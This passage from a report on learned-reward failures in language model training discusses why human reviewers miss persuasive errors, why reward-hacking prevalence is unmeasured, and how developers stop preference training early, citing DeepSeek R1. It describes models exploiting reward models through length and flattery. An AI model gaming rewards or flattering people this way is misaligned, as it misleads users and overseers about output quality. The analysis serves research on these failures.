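Failures are particularly hard to notice when the fault lies in human judgement. Developers who check samples by eye can catch garbled text or a repeated image, but they may approve a persuasive error for the same reasons the labellers did. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent obvious failures.

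None of the sources here, including the surveys, gives a base rate for failures caused by learned rewards. Ulurmak and Kurban consider the studies too different to combine into a single estimate. They point out that an open-ended search for failures doesn't estimate prevalence unless the searchers define what they are sampling from. Wang, Tian and colleagues call the exploitation of surface features, such as length and flattery, the most common form of reward hacking, but give no count.

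Even a complete count of failed releases would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on how well developers choose when to stop training as well as on how often their reward models would fail if training continued. Developers watch for a decline and keep a checkpoint from before it, so a reward model with many bad optima can still produce a good product. R1 would count as a success, although DeepSeek stopped its preference training after 400 steps because it feared that more would harm the model.
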